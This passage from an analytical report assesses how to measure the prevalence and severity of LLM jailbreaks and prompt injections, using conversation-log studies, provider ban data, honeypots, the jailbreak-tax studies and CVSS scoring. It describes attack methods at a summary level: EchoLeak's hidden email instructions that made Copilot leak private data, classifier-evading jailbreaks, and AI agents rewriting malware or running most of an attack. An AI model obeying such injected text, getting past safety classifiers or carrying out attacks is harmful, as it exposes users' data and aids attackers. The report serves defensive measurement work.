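Conversation logs include failed attempts, which incident databases mostly lack. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections totaling 2,224,629 conversations. About 90% came from two collections of ordinary chatbot use, LMSYS and WildChat. Another 78,449 came from events at the DEF CON hacker conference, and 90,665 from ShareGPT, a site that encouraged people to post their "wildest" conversations.

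A program scored the user's messages and the model's answers for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. Creo and colleagues counted a score above 0.5 as toxic and classified the conversations by these scores alone.

| Class | Rule | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful jailbreak | User and model both toxic | 36,288 | 1.6% |
| Failed jailbreak | User toxic, model not | 73,941 | 3.3% |
| Normal | Everything else | 2,114,400 | 95% |

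The 5% figure is closer to the share of conversations that are toxic than to the share that are jailbreak attempts, because programs of this kind mostly react to insults, threats and sexual language. They count a user who swears at a chatbot over a broken spreadsheet as a failed jailbreak, but miss one who politely sets up a role-play and gets dry, technical instructions for making a nerve agent. Creo and colleagues had a fair reason to define jailbreaks by what was said, since intent is hard to measure. The figure depends on the mix of collections too, so adding another hacking contest could change it even if people used chatbots in the same way.

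They mainly asked whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary conversations. They compared the three classes in a sample of 103,981 conversations on 12 measures, such as length and variety of vocabulary. Of the 36 comparisons, 33 showed negligible differences. The largest difference was in length, between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations, with a Cliff's delta of 0.20. Cliff's delta is the chance that a random text from one group scores higher than a random text from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. A value of 0.20 means the jailbreak text is longer in about 60% of pairs.

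Creo and colleagues conclude that there is a practical limit on how complex people's jailbreaks get, and dispute the idea of an endless arms race. Their definition weakens this conclusion, because if many of the "jailbreaks" are people swearing, they should look about as simple as other messages. The result also can't be extended to programs that generate jailbreaks, because they aren't limited by human fatigue or boredom.

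The trend over time is more useful. In WildChat, users' messages stayed about as toxic from month to month, but the model's answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Creo and colleagues attribute this to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. So successes can fall while attempts hold steady, which must be possible for OWASP's explanation to be right. However, this example concerns toxic language, not injection.

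The collections are a poor sample of today's use because they come largely from 2023 and 2024, and people who let researchers publish their conversations may behave differently from other users. The collections also contain chats, not records of agents that read a company's email, so they can't be used to estimate how common indirect prompt injection is.

For the older JailbreakHub collection, Shen and colleagues searched Reddit, Discord and other sites and found 1,405 jailbreak prompts from December 2022 to December 2023. They sorted these by similarity into 131 groups they called communities, and found 28 accounts that had kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. A few persistent people and a limited set of reused texts seem to account for much of the sharing. But these counts of posts don't measure how often people used each prompt, so a jailbreak that 50,000 people copy counts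 the same as one that nobody tries.

The number of variants is also a poor estimate of the number of inventors, because attackers copy existing jailbreaks and each changed request creates another variant of the same template. In January 2025, Google's threat researchers described a handful of failed attempts in which attackers pasted public jailbreaks into Gemini and changed only the final request.

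### What AI companies publish

AI companies are in the best position to measure prevalence because they can see all the conversations on their own services, but they mostly publish totals and selected cases. Anthropic, for example, reports how many accounts it bans for breaking its rules.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
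| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |

(The first row comes from the February update of the transparency page by Anthropic (2025) and the second from the August update by Anthropic (2025). The third comes from No AI Lockout, a campaign about account bans that repeats Anthropic's figures.)

Bans fell by 37% and then more than doubled, but misuse may have changed much less, or even in the opposite direction. The figures don't include the total number of accounts, and they cover every kind of rule-breaking, from spam to weapons. More bans could result from more users, more misuse or better detection.

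Blocking can also raise this count, as it did with malware files, because a person who loses one account can open another. Programs can open accounts in bulk. In April 2025, Microsoft said it was blocking about 1.6 million bot sign-up attempts an hour. Without the number of genuine sign-ups, this rate isn't a prevalence either.

The appeals are only a weak check on whether the bans were correct. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic reversed 1,700 bans, about 3.3% of those appealed and 0.1% of all bans. The share of mistaken bans could be much higher than 0.1%, since fewer than 4% of banned users appealed. It could also be lower than 3.3%, if wrongly banned users are more likely to appeal.

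Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 (67.3%) used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 (6.5%) used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. These percentages apply only to the 832 accounts, not to users in general. Anthropic chose the accounts because it had enough detail about them, and their number is less than 0.06% of the number of bans in just six months of that period.

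Anthropic rated 33% of these accounts as medium risk or higher in the first six months and 56% in the second. Attackers may well have become more dangerous, as Anthropic argues, but a change in which accounts its investigators noticed or could describe in detail could also explain the rise.

The 832 accounts can also be used to test directly whether the number of techniques an attacker uses indicates how dangerous they are. Anthropic compared the accounts with a standard catalogue of attack techniques, such as stealing passwords. The least skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. A state-sponsored operation that Anthropic stopped in 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as some medium-risk attackers. It differed from the others because the model carried out most of the operation by itself.

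Case studies are more detailed but even less representative. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and warns that they are the most notable and novel cases, not typical misuse. Only one, a case of copying a model's abilities, involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. Stronger safeguards may explain that, but so might fewer users or less time on the market. To compare misuse across models, we would need to know how much people used each one.

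In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Companies could publish similar data on jailbreaks, including the number of attempts per million conversations, the share that succeeded, and the error rates of the program used to detect them.

### Decoys and security vendors' sensors

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so almost everything that reaches it is an attack or a scan. For injections, it could be an email inbox that only a test agent reads. If 20 such inboxes receive 60 injections in 30 days, the rate is

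60 / (20 × 30) = 0.1 injections per inbox per day.

This invented figure has a proper denominator, but that denominator consists of decoys. The tester has to post the decoy email addresses where spammers will find them, so the decoys may attract more mass mailings than an ordinary inbox. An attacker targeting a particular company will never write to them. One sender could also have sent all 60 emails, just as a few people using 12 internet addresses could have carried out most of the attacks on VulnCheck's OpenEMR decoys.

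Honeypots are most useful for spotting change. If the same 20 inboxes receive 60 injections one month and 600 the next, something has changed, even if it's only that one sender has a new program. The tester can read the emails to find out what changed.

Security vendors also count the prompts their products block. When real attacks are rare, most of these blocks can be false alarms, as with the judge in the invented report. A vendor that checks a billion prompts a month and wrongly blocks 0.1% of them could announce that it had stopped a million attacks, even if almost none were real. The total would also rise with each new customer. A useful report would give the number of prompts checked and the results of a human review of some of the blocked ones.

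Even when every detection is correct, the number of detections can greatly overstate the number of attackers. Anthropic describes an espionage group, apparently Russian, whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever a security product detected it, repeating this until a version went undetected. A sensor that counts files could record dozens of new variants from this one group. Anthropic also counted more than 20 organisations targeted by the group, which is a better guide to how widely it operated.

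### No cases in 50,000 conversations

The company in the invented report announced 3,000 working jailbreaks. Suppose the chatbot's developer wants to know whether anybody else uses them, so it has people read 50,000 conversations picked at random from the past month. They find none of the jailbreaks, nor anything like them.

The 3/n rule for tests with no successes works here too, and it gives a 95% upper limit on the prevalence. The rule comes from asking how large a share p of all conversations could contain the attack and still leave a 5% chance of finding none:

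(1 − p)^50,000 = 0.05

p ≈ 3 / 50,000 = 0.00006, or 6 per 100,000.

If the chatbot has ten million conversations a day, anywhere from zero to about 600 of them could contain the attack.

This assumes that the readers recognise every case. If they miss half, each conversation with the attack has only half the chance of adding to the count, and the limit doubles. In general,

upper limit ≈ 3 / (number of conversations × share of cases detected).

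| Share of cases detected | Upper limit per 100,000 conversations | Upper limit per day, at ten million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 600 |
| 50% | 12 | 1,200 |
| 10% | 60 | 6,000 |
| 1% | 600 | 60,000 |

The developer could get back to a limit of 6 per 100,000 by reviewing 100,000 conversations with the detector that misses half, or five million with one that misses 99%.

The provider first has to estimate how many cases its readers miss. It could hide 100 conversations with known jailbreaks among the 50,000 and count how many the readers find. If they find 50, the true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%. Cautiously using 40% instead of 50% raises the upper limit on prevalence from 12 to 15 per 100,000. Even 15 may be too low, because readers will probably find known jailbreaks more easily than new ones.

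The calculation doesn't use the number 3,000, so the limit would be the same if the company had found three jailbreaks or three million. But the number of possible variants could affect how many cases the detector catches. If the developer only searches for the 3,000 exact texts, it will miss anyone who uses a different wording. If a generator can easily produce new wordings, such a search might detect 1% of cases or fewer, and finding none would be very weak evidence that the jailbreaks are rare.

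The limit also applies only to the month the developer sampled. If the company publishes its jailbreaks the following week, use could rise quickly. The limit applies to conversations, not people, so a rate of 6 per 100,000 might mean hundreds of curious users who each try the attack once a day, or one person running a program. To tell these apart, the developer would also have to count accounts and check whether several belong to the same person.

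Running a tested detector on a random sample of one service's conversations would give the best evidence of how often people use a jailbreak there. Most readers will have to rely on other figures, and the table compares what they can learn from each.

| Source | What it counts | Denominator | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web scans | Pages or hosts with an injection | Pages or hosts searched | How common injections with known wording are on the public web | Jailbreaks, attacks by email, or how often agents meet an injection |
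| Incident records | Failures and flaws that someone made public | Usually none | That a kind of failure has happened, and what followed | How many attempts failed, or how many successes nobody reported |
| Conversation logs | Conversations that match a definition | All conversations in the collection | Attempts and successes among those users | Use on other services, or attacks that the definition leaves out |
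| Provider data | Bans, blocked attempts or selected cases | All accounts or conversations, if the company publishes the total | Prevalence on that service, if the company reviews a random sample and tests its detector | Prevalence elsewhere, or any rate at all when the total is missing |
| Honeypots | Attacks on decoys | Number of decoys × days | That mass attacks are under way, and when they change | Attacks on chosen targets, or the number of attackers |
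| Vendors' sensors | Alerts from customers' systems | Prompts or files checked | Changes across a stable group of customers | The number of real attacks, unless people review the alerts |
| Variant counts | Texts that worked in a test | Texts tried | How often one tester's search succeeded against one system | Whether anyone else uses the attack |

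## Measuring severity

A jailbreak that nobody uses yet can still matter if using it would do a lot of harm. The harm depends on how useful the answers are to the attacker, how many kinds of request the jailbreak works for, and what data the model can access and what actions it can take. Rewording the attack changes none of these, so a jailbreak with thirty known variants can be less severe than a jailbreak with only one.

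Jiang, Li and colleagues point out that the usual jailbreak tests label each answer "yes" or "no" and don't measure how harmful it is.

### How good the answers are

A model that has stopped refusing may still give bad answers. This is hard to test with real weapons questions, because few people can tell whether a bomb recipe would work. The tester also needs to know how well the same model would have answered without safeguards. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both problems by making models refuse questions with known answers. They told or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or maths, then used jailbreaks to get answers to 1,000 biosecurity questions and 1,000 school maths problems. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they rewrote maths problems to involve topics such as bombs and drug trafficking, which triggered the model's own safeguards.

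They define the loss of accuracy as the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy.

Jailbroken accuracy leaves out refusals, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers that the attacker gets.

The tax, meaning the loss of accuracy, varied widely across the eight attacks. PAIR, which keeps rewriting the request, reduced the 70-billion-parameter Llama's accuracy on school maths by up to 91%, which would take it from its normal 94% of problems right to about 8%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions, reduced accuracy very little. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got answers more than 99% of the time, but jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 26%.

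Nikolić et al. found no clear relationship between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy. Suppose the invented report has 1,000 real successes. The attacker gets 900 correct answers at 90% accuracy, but only 80 at 8% accuracy, and has to work out which 80 they are.

More recent results are less reassuring. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on Claude models using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from people who had attacked real safeguards, and 19 of them hide the request in a code. The table gives the share of correct answers for the weakest model and for the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest thinking setting. The jailbroken figures are averages over all the jailbreaks.

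| Questions | Haiku 4.5, normal | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, normal | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

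Jailbreaking reduced Haiku 4.5's accuracy by 33.1% on average and Opus 4.6's by 7.7%. Most of Opus's loss came from the cloning questions, and its average loss on the other four question sets was about 3.5%. Even on cloning, the jailbroken Opus did better than Haiku without a jailbreak. Attackers care about how good the answers are, so a stronger model can be more dangerous even when jailbreaking greatly reduces its accuracy.

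### Why the two studies disagree

Nikolić et al. found that the jailbreak tax was about the same for larger and smaller Llama models, whereas Zhu et al. found that it shrank as Claude models improved. Differences between the attacks probably explain much of this. PAIR rewrites the request, and even a very capable model can't restore a detail lost in the rewriting. Nikolić et al. tried to prevent such losses by telling the attacking model not to change the question. A code preserves the whole question for any model that can decode it. In transcripts, Zhu et al. found that Opus 4.5 could decode several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not, and that models answered more accurately when they decoded successfully.

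The measured loss of accuracy also depends on the type of question. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% right, so Haiku would lose about 70% of its accuracy on WMDP if a jailbreak reduced it to guessing. A model that has to write out a number can lose almost all of its accuracy. Zhu et al. also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker might.

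Zhu et al. work at Anthropic and tested only its models, using harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones. Most of their jailbreaks no longer get past Anthropic's classifiers, but Boundary Point Jailbreaking still does. This automated attack searches for text that gets a request past the classifier when placed in front of it. It evaded the classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology requests, depending on the model, and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy on the science questions by only 2%.

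A single run of this attack produced 135 different texts. Zhu et al. compared how well each text fooled the classifier with how much it reduced accuracy, and found essentially no relationship (a correlation of −0.07). An attacker who has one of the good texts gains almost nothing in answer quality from the rest, even though a report could count them as 135 jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks may still reduce a model's performance more on longer tasks. Zhu et al. tested nine of the jailbreaks on a research agent based on a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals. The agent scored 58.6% on open-ended biology tasks without a jailbreak. It lost an average of 40% of that score when jailbroken, while the same model lost 8% to 15% on the single questions. This may be because mistakes accumulate. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row and accuracy per answer falls from 90% to 88%, the chance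 of getting all ten right falls from 35% to 28%. Zhu et al. call the agent results preliminary, partly because an attacker would probably adapt the jailbreaks to agents better than they did.

Long harmful projects also need a jailbreak that works on many different requests. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as recipes for consistently getting harmful, accurate information over many exchanges. Suppose a project requires answers to 20 questions. FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on 75% of requests, so one universal jailbreak would get about 15 of the answers, while a thousand jailbreaks that work only on the same question would get one.

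### One email rated 9.3 out of 10

The severity of an indirect prompt injection depends mostly on what the model can access. In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists emails, stored files, Teams chats and internal documents among the data Copilot could access.

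The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that Microsoft had already fixed EchoLeak and that there was no evidence of anyone using it maliciously. Its CVSS score was nonetheless 9.3 out of 10, in the critical range.

CVSS version 3.1 calculates this score from eight ratings, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-25212 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot* (2025) lists for EchoLeak. The attack works over a network, is not complex, and needs neither an account nor any action by the victim. Its effects spread beyond the flawed component. It can expose a great deal of confidential data and alter a little, but it doesn't take the service down. The CVSS formula turns the first four ratings into 3.89 for exploitability and the other four into 4.72 for impact, and then gives

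1.08 × (3.89 + 4.72) ≈ 9.3.

The next table changes some of the ratings and leaves the rest as they were.

| Version of the attack | CVSS 3.1 score |
|---|---|
| EchoLeak as scored | 9.3 |
| The effects stay within the flawed component | 8.2 |
| The attacker can alter a little data but read none | 5.8 |
| The attack affects neither data nor service | 0 |

The museum chatbot from the invented cases, which writes poems against its instructions, would probably get a 0 whether one rewording worked or 40,000 did. The thousands of web injections that ask a model for random numbers would also score far below EchoLeak in most products.

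But CVSS can miss serious harm from jailbreaks. The hypothetical jailbreak that extracts real help with a biological weapon exposes no private data and breaks no service, so the formula could give it a 0 too. Intigriti, which runs bug bounties, argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but less suitable for AI safety. CERT/CC, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, described two jailbreaks as having low severity on their own, although one affected products from eight vendors and the other from seven.

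### Scales made for AI

Several organisations have proposed scales that fit AI systems better. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, published a formula for scoring jailbreaks. Anthropic drafted a scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity in mid-2026. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). OWASP has a system for rating flaws in AI agents, which was at version 0.8 in mid-2026.

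| Scale | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework | Share of vendors affected, share of models affected, range of subjects, quality of the answers |
| Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (draft) | Gain over existing tools, range of tasks, ease of turning it into an attack, ease of finding it |
| Frontier Model Forum's proposal | Gain in capability, scope, ease of deployment |
| OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System | CVSS 4.0 score, risk factors of the agent, threat level, protections in place |

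None of these inputs is a count of variants. The jailbreak scales measure how many different things one technique can do or how many systems it works on. OWASP's ten risk factors for agents include how independently the agent acts and which tools it can use, according to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, a summary of the system. The same injected sentence should therefore score higher against an assistant that can make payments than against one that only writes summaries.

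0DIN's formula is the easiest to check. It gives a jailbreak up to 10 points, divided among the four inputs. The table shows how the formula scores the example in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*.

| Input | Most points possible | Result in the example | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors affected | 2.5 | 3 of 5 | 1.50 |
| Models affected | 1.5 | 7 of 10 | 1.05 |
| Subjects it works on | 3 | 2 of 3 | 2.00 |
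| Average quality of the answers | 3 | 80% | 2.40 |
| Total | 10 | | 6.95 |

If someone found another thousand wordings that did the same things, the score would still be 6.95. 0DIN publishes a count for its scanning tool, which runs more than 450 test attacks, but that count measures how much the tool tests.

Because the formula adds its inputs, though, a jailbreak that gave worthless answers but affected every vendor, model and subject would still score 2.5 + 1.5 + 3 = 7 points, slightly more than the one in the example. In practice, 0DIN might not count a model as affected if its answers were useless, but the formula alone doesn't prevent such a score.

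Anthropic's draft assigns the lowest of five levels to a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, however many tasks it works on. It also lowers the score for capability gain if only some of the outputs work and only an expert can pick them out, so many flawed answers count for less than a few reliable ones.

A large number of variants could still affect Anthropic's score indirectly. If thousands of wordings work, an attacker is more likely to find one by chance, which would raise the score for how easy the jailbreak is to find. A technique reaches the maximum for that score as soon as it is public, after which more variants would not raise it.

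Severity can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, this would have helped attackers significantly. Today every scanner detects it, so the model would give them no added advantage. The results from Zhu et al. suggest that severity can also rise, because the same code that confuses a weak model may get excellent answers from its successor.

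### Do variants make a flaw harder to fix?

There is a reasonable objection to leaving variants out. Even if each success does the same harm, many variants might keep the developer from fixing the flaw, so that the harm lasts longer:

total harm = harm per success × successes per day × days until the fix.

The number of known variants can indicate risk if the defence works by matching text. Suppose a filter blocks each jailbreak one day after its first use. An attacker with one text can continue for a day, while one with 3,000 texts can use one a day for more than eight years. The size of the collection determines how long the attack lasts. But an attacker with a generator that writes one new working text a day could continue indefinitely without a collection. The rate at which the generator produces new variants, compared with the speed of blocking, then matters more than the total.

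The number of variants matters less when a defence recognises the technique they share. According to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way around Claude Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded with a classifier that blocks over 99% of attempts to use it. Known variants can speed up such a repair, since Peng and colleagues found that a filter trained on many imitations of a jailbreak worked much better. Variants still matter, though. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 tries would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Blocking 99% could also mean that a few wordings always work, which would be worse for the developer once attackers found them.

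The argument fails when the developer limits what the system may do. If an assistant can't send data outside the company, no rewording of an email will get the data out. Positive Technologies attributes EchoLeak to Copilot's failure to separate material with different levels of trust. Separating outside emails from private files would address every wording at once, but it would make the assistant less useful because people want it to answer emails using their files.

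The limit also has to work. EchoLeak relied partly on bypassing an existing rule about which websites a page may exchange data with. The developer has to find and close the gap in that rule, which takes the same work whether attackers have one email that exploits it or a thousand.

Limits of this kind are harder to apply to jailbreaks, because the answer itself usually does the harm. A developer can restrict access to dangerous abilities, and Anthropic says it expects to block hacking tasks on Fable 5 until it can better limit them to trusted users. Until then, it depends on classifiers, which attackers can try to fool with new wording. Variants are therefore a bigger obstacle to fixing jailbreaks than to fixing injections.

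On Anthropic's scale, assessors can raise a jailbreak's level if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model that will take a long time to patch. This doesn't require counting variants, so it could apply to a jailbreak with only one known wording.

A flaw can also stay open because nobody fixes it. In May 2026, FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported that a public jailbreak written for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so attackers didn't need a new variant. Low-skill attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks.
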